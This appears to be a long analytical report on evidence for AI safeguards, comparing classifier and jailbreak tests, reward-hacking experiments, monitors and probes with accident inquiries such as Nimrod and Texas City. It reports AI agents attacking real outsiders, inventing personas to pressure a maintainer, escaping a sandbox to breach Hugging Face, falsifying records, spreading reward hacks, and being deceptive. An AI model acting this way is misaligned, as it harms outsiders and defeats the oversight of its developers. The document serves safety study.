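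The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Shamir and colleagues propose priorities to address these problems, such as setting thresholds in advance and building independent capacity to test models, but they do not report that any of the three governments has acted on them. Their account came out only in July 2026, so some fixes may be under way.

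RAND has held similar exercises about US policy. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) report on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants advised on the government's response as members of a simulated National Security Council committee. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) propose new capabilities, such as early-warning systems, for a scenario about AI and biological threats. These exercises are meant to produce policy ideas, so the lack of a list of fixes is less of a failing than it would be for a company that had rehearsed its own response.

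The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published clearer evidence of follow-up to its June 2024 exercise, which included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, as is standard practice. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency put the lessons into a playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents and tested a draft in a second exercise. Testing the draft was a good step that many organizers skip. But the playbook covers cooperation between organizations and doesn't show whether the companies closed the gaps in their own procedures.

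Frontier developers have published even less. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked them whether they had held a full live emergency drill in the past 12 months, which is more demanding than a tabletop exercise. The Chinese developer Z.ai ticked the box to say it had, as it did for the November 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but its answer doesn't show what the drill found. OpenAI and Anthropic answered in their own words and named no drill. Anthropic pointed to its published policies. OpenAI described response leads, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used in 2025 on an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. That withdrawal is better evidence than a rehearsal that OpenAI can withdraw a model, but not that it can do so quickly in a more dangerous case.

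Part of the reason may be that there is not yet much to rehearse. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, described the field as still in the early stages of developing ways to share information about incidents, report them and respond to them. Developers could nonetheless publish how many findings an exercise produced, how many they had closed after 90 days and how long a repeat test took, without revealing to attackers where the remaining weaknesses are.

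## Tests of safeguards on AI systems

Testers can attack an AI safeguard hundreds of thousands of times, while a retailer can rehearse a data leak only a few times a year. Testers can also repeat the same attacks with the safeguard off, which gives them a baseline that annual reports and insurance claims lack. But the company that built the safeguard often chooses the attacks, judges the system's answers and decides what to publish.

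### Classifiers that screen dangerous requests

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations. Staff list permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and a language model writes the conversations from that list. In the original design, one classifier screened the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

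*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported early results from an automated test about chemical weapons, in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers on. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers had removed attempts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not the success rate of attackers in general.

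The same study included a large human test, but of a different version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours, and nobody submitted a jailbreak that drew even half-detailed answers to all ten dangerous questions. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The version that was cheaper to run and refused less had not faced the same human attackers. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but anyone who quotes the 4,700 hours alongside the 0.38% is combining results from two different versions.

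A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness, refusals and cost on the same system, comparing the older design with three newer ones. A "serious weakness" here is a technique that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
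|---|---|---|---|
| Older: separate checks on request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final: a reading of the model's internal activity does the first screening | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence is strongest for lower cost. If the older design adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final one adds less than 1%. On a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05% with the final one. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. An average rate can also hide differences between users. The 2025 classifiers wrongly refused chemistry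 questions more often than other questions, so a chemistry teacher would notice them more than most users would.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would reveal one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and questions also changed between tests.

All of these figures come from Anthropic's staff, who set the questions and the scoring, though the attackers included outsiders recruited through the security company HackerOne. Government testers in Britain and the United States also attacked various versions. Experts working outside the bounty program broke the third design in the table, and *Updates on AISI's work*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists a February 2026 finding of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

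Classifiers therefore make an attack take more time and effort but do not make it impossible. The one serious weakness in the final design took 30 hours to find. That would discourage most curious people but not a determined group, and once somebody publishes a technique, others can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. Neither study measured how many people would have used the answers to build a weapon, so the drop in harmful answers cannot be read as an estimate of how much harm was prevented.

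Classifiers also add little protection to models that anyone can download, because users can run the model without them. Developers of such models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI found this effective for models that work with proteins, but further training by someone else may undo the effect.

### Guardrails and governance platforms for sale

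Most deployers buy their guardrails and have much less evidence of how well they work. Few independent tests of commercial guardrails report all three of attacks stopped, ordinary requests refused and cost, and nobody appears to have published a trial of whether a governance platform reduces incidents. Woods and Seymour found a similar gap in the evidence on ordinary security products.

Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises that its guardrail stops 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks only 1% of other messages. A bank uses it on a chatbot that receives 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them attacks. The guardrail stops nearly all the attacks, but it also blocks about 1,000 harmless messages a day, which make up 99% of everything it blocks. The bank may well respond to complaints by setting the guardrail to record suspicious messages without blocking them. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, the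 guardrail would block about 50 harmless messages a day, which a small team could review.

The advertised 99% also depends on which attacks the vendor tried. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor, an AI that reviews another AI's actions, missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A vendor that tried several sets of attacks could publish the most flattering result without saying anything false.

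A buyer can get better evidence fairly cheaply. Anthropic ran the final design of its safeguard on real traffic for a month, without blocking anything, to see what it would have refused. A bank could ask for the same kind of trial before signing a contract. It could then hire testers to attack a copy of its chatbot, both with the guardrail on and with it off.

To test a governance platform, the bank could have staff set up 20 harmless AI tools without registering them, half in departments that use the platform and half in departments still waiting for it. It could then count how many in each group the compliance office finds within a month. The comparison would show whether the platform improves the inventory of AI tools, but not whether anyone acts on it.

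### Telling a model that its target is real

Some safeguards consist mainly of giving a model information, such as who might get hurt. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, UK AISI replayed the situation in a simulation to see whether better information would have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

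On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue from the edited summary. In separate runs, they stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

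After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with all 16 added, it still attacked in every run.

An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section stating that the model should not attack, it still attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%, which is still alarming for an unambiguous order. A company would normally put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

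Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models often explained away the evidence. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but they could not check this without details of Anthropic's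 training.

The experiment measured the model's own restraint rather than the safety of a released product. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the original test ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's generally released models, and that the replay also left such classifiers off. The replay was also a simulation, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. But the result is more independent than most, because a government body designed the experiment and agreed to share its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

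It also gives companies a reason to distrust the convenient test of asking a model about imaginary victims. A developer could publish a model's excellent answers to thousands of such questions and still learn little about what the model does 10 hours into a difficult task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments have to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, and a model without access cannot attack outsiders, whatever it believes about them.

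### Rejecting a cheat without stopping it

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams and have another AI review their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether rejecting one agent's cheating keeps the others from cheating. The study consists of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to report a problem it could not solve as specified. In many of the experiments, agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' work.

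Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) still cheated. The 7% and 34% rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated.

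A company with this reviewer could truthfully report that it rejects more than 99% of cheats. That number matters because a rejected cheat never reaches a customer. If 1,000 agents submit work and the reviewer misses 1 cheat in 172, fewer than one cheat gets through on average when 7% of the agents cheat, and about two get through when 34% do. With a reviewer that misses one cheat in ten, an average of 7 and 34 get through. Rejection protects the product as long as the reviewer remains excellent, but it does much less to stop cheating from spreading.

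One possible reason is that a cheat labeled as rejected still shows a working method to anyone reading the record. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. Deleting them would make the safeguard less visible and perhaps more effective.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early. In teams where nobody had labeled the cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one honest teammate warned the group, and 2 of 80 after two did. But in another experiment, once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

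The visible check could even cause the cheating. Of 68 lone agents that read an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect the same of people who learn exactly what their employer measures.

These results may not carry over to ordinary work, since most tasks have an honest way to succeed and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Vaid plans to release the data when a journal publishes the article, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the analysis. The choice of model also mattered greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so changing the model might help a deployer more with this problem than adding a reviewer.

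### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Developers often summarize safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores measure anything apart from how capable a model is. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and combined them into one capability score. This single score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.
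2. They collected the same models' results on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher number always meant safer.
3. They calculated how closely the two rankings of models matched, from 100% for identical rankings through 0% for unrelated ones to −100% for opposite ones.

The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which developers used to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. On these measures, a developer could improve its "alignment" by training a larger model on more data.

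Suppose that, across the industry, a model's safety score is typically 40 plus half its capability score. A company's old model scores 60 for capability and 70 for safety. Its new model, which is simply bigger, scores 80 on both. The company correctly announces a ten-point gain in safety, but the formula predicts the same gain even if the company did no safety work. A competitor's model scores 60 for capability and 76 for safety. Its safety score is lower than the new model's, but six points higher than the formula predicts.

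A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. But the same model may be more useful to a criminal, and a test of helpful answers would give it a higher score for that. A low correlation does not guarantee quality, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have one. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

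The models in that study are now old, and later tests of conduct show a different pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. More capable models often scored worse on this benchmark, so a developer could not improve its score just by training a bigger model.

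The 0% for GPT-5.5 is only partly reassuring, because when that model stopped short of an attack, the main reason it wrote down was that the attack was impractical, not that it was wrong. Newer Anthropic models also scored very well, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Both recognized much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. A safety score can now rise because a model has become better at recognizing the test, and Ren and colleagues did not design their method to detect this.

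### Proofs that a machine can check

The evidence for some safeguards does not depend on trusting anyone's choice of tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in mathematical proofs about software. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers use to build other software. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, including ones that people had missed for years.

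*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can find bugs but cannot show that none remain, whereas a proof covers every possible input. An input of only 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so a computer trying a billion per second would never get through a noticeable fraction of them.

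A person would need more than five years without sleep to read 180 million lines of proof at one line a second, but nobody has to, because a much simpler program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The result of that check is evidence about the software, while the size of the proof, like the length of a safety manual, measures only effort. An outsider with the code and the proof can run the check again.

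Proofs like these used to be too expensive for most software. People spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

Claude proved only narrow results, though. One kind of result is that a test program that is built from the library for a RISC-V chip and does one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful because attackers often use memory errors to break into computers. It does not rule out memory errors on larger inputs or in parts of the library that the test program never uses. It also does not show that the library gives correct answers, since a useless program that rejected every file would pass the same proof.

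Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its mathematical description of the program and its statement of what the program should do. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in writing the description and the statement correctly. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but their argument does not depend on their motives. A proof also relies on the underlying software working correctly. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program whose proof was sound, but testing found a memory error in the software that ran it.

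These proofs cover ordinary software, not AI models. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of helping someone build a weapon or deceiving a user, so a developer has nothing precise to prove about a chatbot's conduct. The proofs can still help a deployer, because an attacker who finds a flaw in an old file-reading library may not need to fool the chatbot.

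### Reading a model's internal activity

A developer that cannot prove how a model will behave can still monitor it. Monitors usually read what a model writes and does, but the bad arguments in the replay show a weakness in this approach. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that reads the numbers inside the model while it runs could, in principle, detect a problem that the written reasoning hides.

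The first screening stage of Anthropic's newest classifiers is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to estimate whether a conversation is dangerous. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations on to a classifier that needs more computation.

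People can check this kind of probe against conversations they have already judged for danger. A monitor meant to reveal a model's intentions is harder to check because nobody has a reliable record of what the model intended. Vaid used a probe to test whether agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed, a small open model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The difference is consistent with agents treating acceptance as permission, but the margins of error overlap, and the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

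In the final design, Anthropic bases refusals on the combined score of its screening probe and a classifier that uses more compute, rather than on the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that an earlier version of the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Outsiders would struggle to test the probe directly because that requires access to the model's internal numbers, which Anthropic does not offer to the public.

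An unreliable monitor can still strengthen another safeguard if the two miss different attacks. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and a monitor misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. If the monitor misses every attack that the classifier misses, 5% still get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed with a classifier less closely than two classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

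## Accident inquiries and AI incident reports

A monitor that does well in tests prevents nothing if nobody runs it on the system that goes wrong. Accident investigators can reconstruct which safeguards were working when the accident happened, who saw the warnings and what they did next. Three questions make accidents in very different industries easier to compare: which control prevented, detected or limited the harm, which visible measure was in place but did none of these, and who had the power to stop the operation.

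### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe inside a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire started, and it had no automatic fire suppression, so no control prevented the accident or limited the harm.

The visible measure was a safety case, a structured argument about the Nimrod aircraft's risks. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), described the document in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. No one at the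 Nimrod's home base helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The Nimrod safety case had not dealt properly with 40% of the hazards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. A further 30% were still "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Anyone who checked the hazard list instead of watching the slides could probably have seen that the work was unfinished.

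Few people felt a need to check the Nimrod's safety because they assumed it was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. But a fleet with a 2% chance each year of a fire like XV230's still has a 55% chance of going 30 years without one.

The ministry could have refused the safety case or grounded the aircraft. It had some warning, since Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1998 report had drawn attention to low staffing and declining experience. But the organization responsible for maintaining the aircraft was under heavy pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* found that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority.

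Haddon-Cave nonetheless calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the military to keep them, but to make them short and write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for reasons why it is.

His advice to write safety cases in-house is compatible with the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them, because writing an argument and checking it are different jobs. The people who run a system know best how it fails, so they should write the argument, and someone who does not answer to them should look for flaws in it. OpenAI hopes to develop safety cases for training its models, and it will need both in-house writers and independent reviewers.

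### Texas City's injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack into the open air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, published its final report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2007. It found that a tower's level gauge gave a false reading and that a high-level alarm failed to sound. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit for contractors working on another project. Moving the trailers would have saved lives even if the same instruments had failed.

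BP's visible measure was the refinery's injury rate, which in 2004 was about a third of the industry average. The rate mostly reflected accidents to individual workers, such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a gauge works. The board concluded that relying on the rate had given BP a false picture of the danger. BP could also have looked at deaths at the refinery, where 23 people had died in the 30 years before the explosion.

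Suppose that each year a refinery has 20 minor injuries and a 1 in 500 chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Managers fit better handrails but put off repairs to the gauges. Injuries fall to 10 a year, while the annual chance of an explosion rises to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.03 to 0.3 a year, but the refinery will probably go the next decade without an explosion, so its safety record will look excellent. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in rude or inaccurate chatbot answers as evidence that it can contain its most capable agents.

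Supervisors could have stopped the restart, and nobody carried out the safety review that BP's rules called for beforehand. More senior managers had passed up several chances over the years to replace the vent stack with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. The people in the trailers could have left, but nobody told them about the restart.

### Deepwater Horizon's record and its spill plan

Five years later, on April 20, 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) uses the accident to show how multiple layers of defense can fail together. The cement did not seal the well, and neither did the blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves on the seabed.

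Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its own statistics, and gave its executives safety bonuses for that year.

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work. Hours before the explosion, a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation for the reading, according to the presidential commission that investigated the spill. The authority to stop work was of little use because the crew believed the test had gone well. Lifeboats and a nearby supply ship did limit the loss of life, and 115 people survived.

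BP also had a spill plan, which its regulator had approved. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, although none live in the Gulf, and one of its named advisers was a scientist who had died years earlier. According to the plan, BP and its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days. Skimming vessels collected about 3% of that, or 150,000 barrels, which was less than the plan's figure for a single day. Lee Clarke's theory of "fantasy documents" would predict this kind of gap between plan and performance.

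### What audits lead companies to fix

Auditors could in principle have caught all this beforehand, but Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process used to write them, not whether their arguments were sound. He quotes a witness at an earlier British rail inquiry who complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

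In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae classified several hundred corrective actions from safety audits. Most dealt with documents and other parts of the management system, and few directly addressed a serious hazard.

For example, an auditor might notice that a refinery has no recent calibration record for a tank's level gauge. The company can close the audit finding by locating and filing the record or by testing the gauge, but only the test could reveal a fault like the one at Texas City.

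The study counted corrective actions, not accidents, so it does not show that audits fail to prevent harm. Companies may fix physical hazards through inspections and maintenance and leave the paperwork to auditors. National fatality figures don't settle whether audits work either. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) considers why auditing may have done little for New Zealanders, who are twice as likely to be killed at work as Australians, but the two countries' mix of jobs could explain part of that gap. Le Coze and Dupré cite a broadly favorable study of one audit system at a petrochemical company, though the researchers thought the system would be less suitable for workplaces that rely on improvisation.

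An accident investigator talks to operators, engineers and managers about how the work gets done, and compares their accounts. After one accident, the French authorities asked why investigators did not carry out such inquiries beforehand, which Le Coze and Dupré think is a good question. An AI developer could commission the same kind of inquiry into a test that went well.

### The Hugging Face breach

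OpenAI had to conduct an inquiry after a test in July 2026. It was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from the other agents. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. Three sources make it possible to compare what staff saw with what they did: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and two news reports on the company's longer technical account, Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

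| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal software service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and tests resumed |
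| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and discovered that its own agents were responsible |

By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where, Sabin reports, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

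OpenAI's controls did not prevent the breach at Hugging Face or detect it in time. In a July statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that luck may also have helped, since the attack wound down after many of the OpenAI agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

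The sandbox was the visible measure that failed, but OpenAI also had a good monitor that it was not using in these tests. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

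OpenAI had also left out the instructions and surrounding software that come with ChatGPT, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restraints. In later tests, those instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A test that removes a model's restraints depends more heavily on containment and on someone monitoring it.

With little effort, OpenAI could also have given agents a way to report that they couldn't solve a task. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a check on their methods, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The company now trains models to report a broken task or stop safely.

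Staff had the power to stop the test on June 27, and on July 5 they dealt with the outage before they understood its cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the breach mainly as a security problem. A security team naturally responds to a break-in by removing the stolen credentials and restoring the service, and has less reason to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone had started cooperating.

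OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is probably the most useful change, because a tired engineer no longer has to prove that something is wrong before interrupting a colleague's work.

### Who investigates the investigators' client?

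METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days inside OpenAI examining the breach and reviewed about 1,300 agents' records. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators checked, though only on a small scale. Crash investigators do not face this problem, because an aircraft cannot alter its own flight recorder.

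The terms of the inquiry excluded most of the information needed to determine who could have called a halt. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and excluded the compromise of its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. METR acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

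The Nimrod inquiry examined events going back 30 years and criticized the officials who had accepted the safety case. The public has an outside account of what the agents did in the Hugging Face breach, but the only public account of OpenAI's management decisions comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

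Governments may not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty applies to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was used only internally. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, however, which could reveal documents that METR was not asked to examine.

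### The British test

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while running hacking exercises on seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code.

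The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Both took ordinary precautions and did not know they were part of an AI test. AISI concedes that in several cases little besides such precautions stopped the agent from succeeding. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

On July 28, three days after the behavior began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring was not designed to watch the agents, so a less noticeable attack might have lasted longer.

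AISI's sandbox worked as intended, since no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the sandbox protected the institute's other systems but not outsiders. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time.

No one had told the agents not to deceive outsiders either, because AISI did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. Information about the target would probably not have been enough by itself, given how often Mythos 5 still attacked in the replay by Järviniemi and colleagues.

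AISI's quick response compares well with OpenAI's decision to continue in June, but AISI also had an easier decision. Within minutes of looking, its staff found malicious code aimed at a real project, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents leaving messages for one another.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the theft followed months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

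In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack, and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

If that is right, a better guardrail on the tool might have stopped the theft, or it might have led patient, well-funded attackers to look for another way in. The published accounts are not enough to firmly answer any of the three questions, including who could have blocked the transfers. But they suggest that a deployer should review an AI tool as it would a new employee with the same access. A company could have a thorough policy on what its staff may type into a chatbot and still not review what the tool can access.

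### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1

In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

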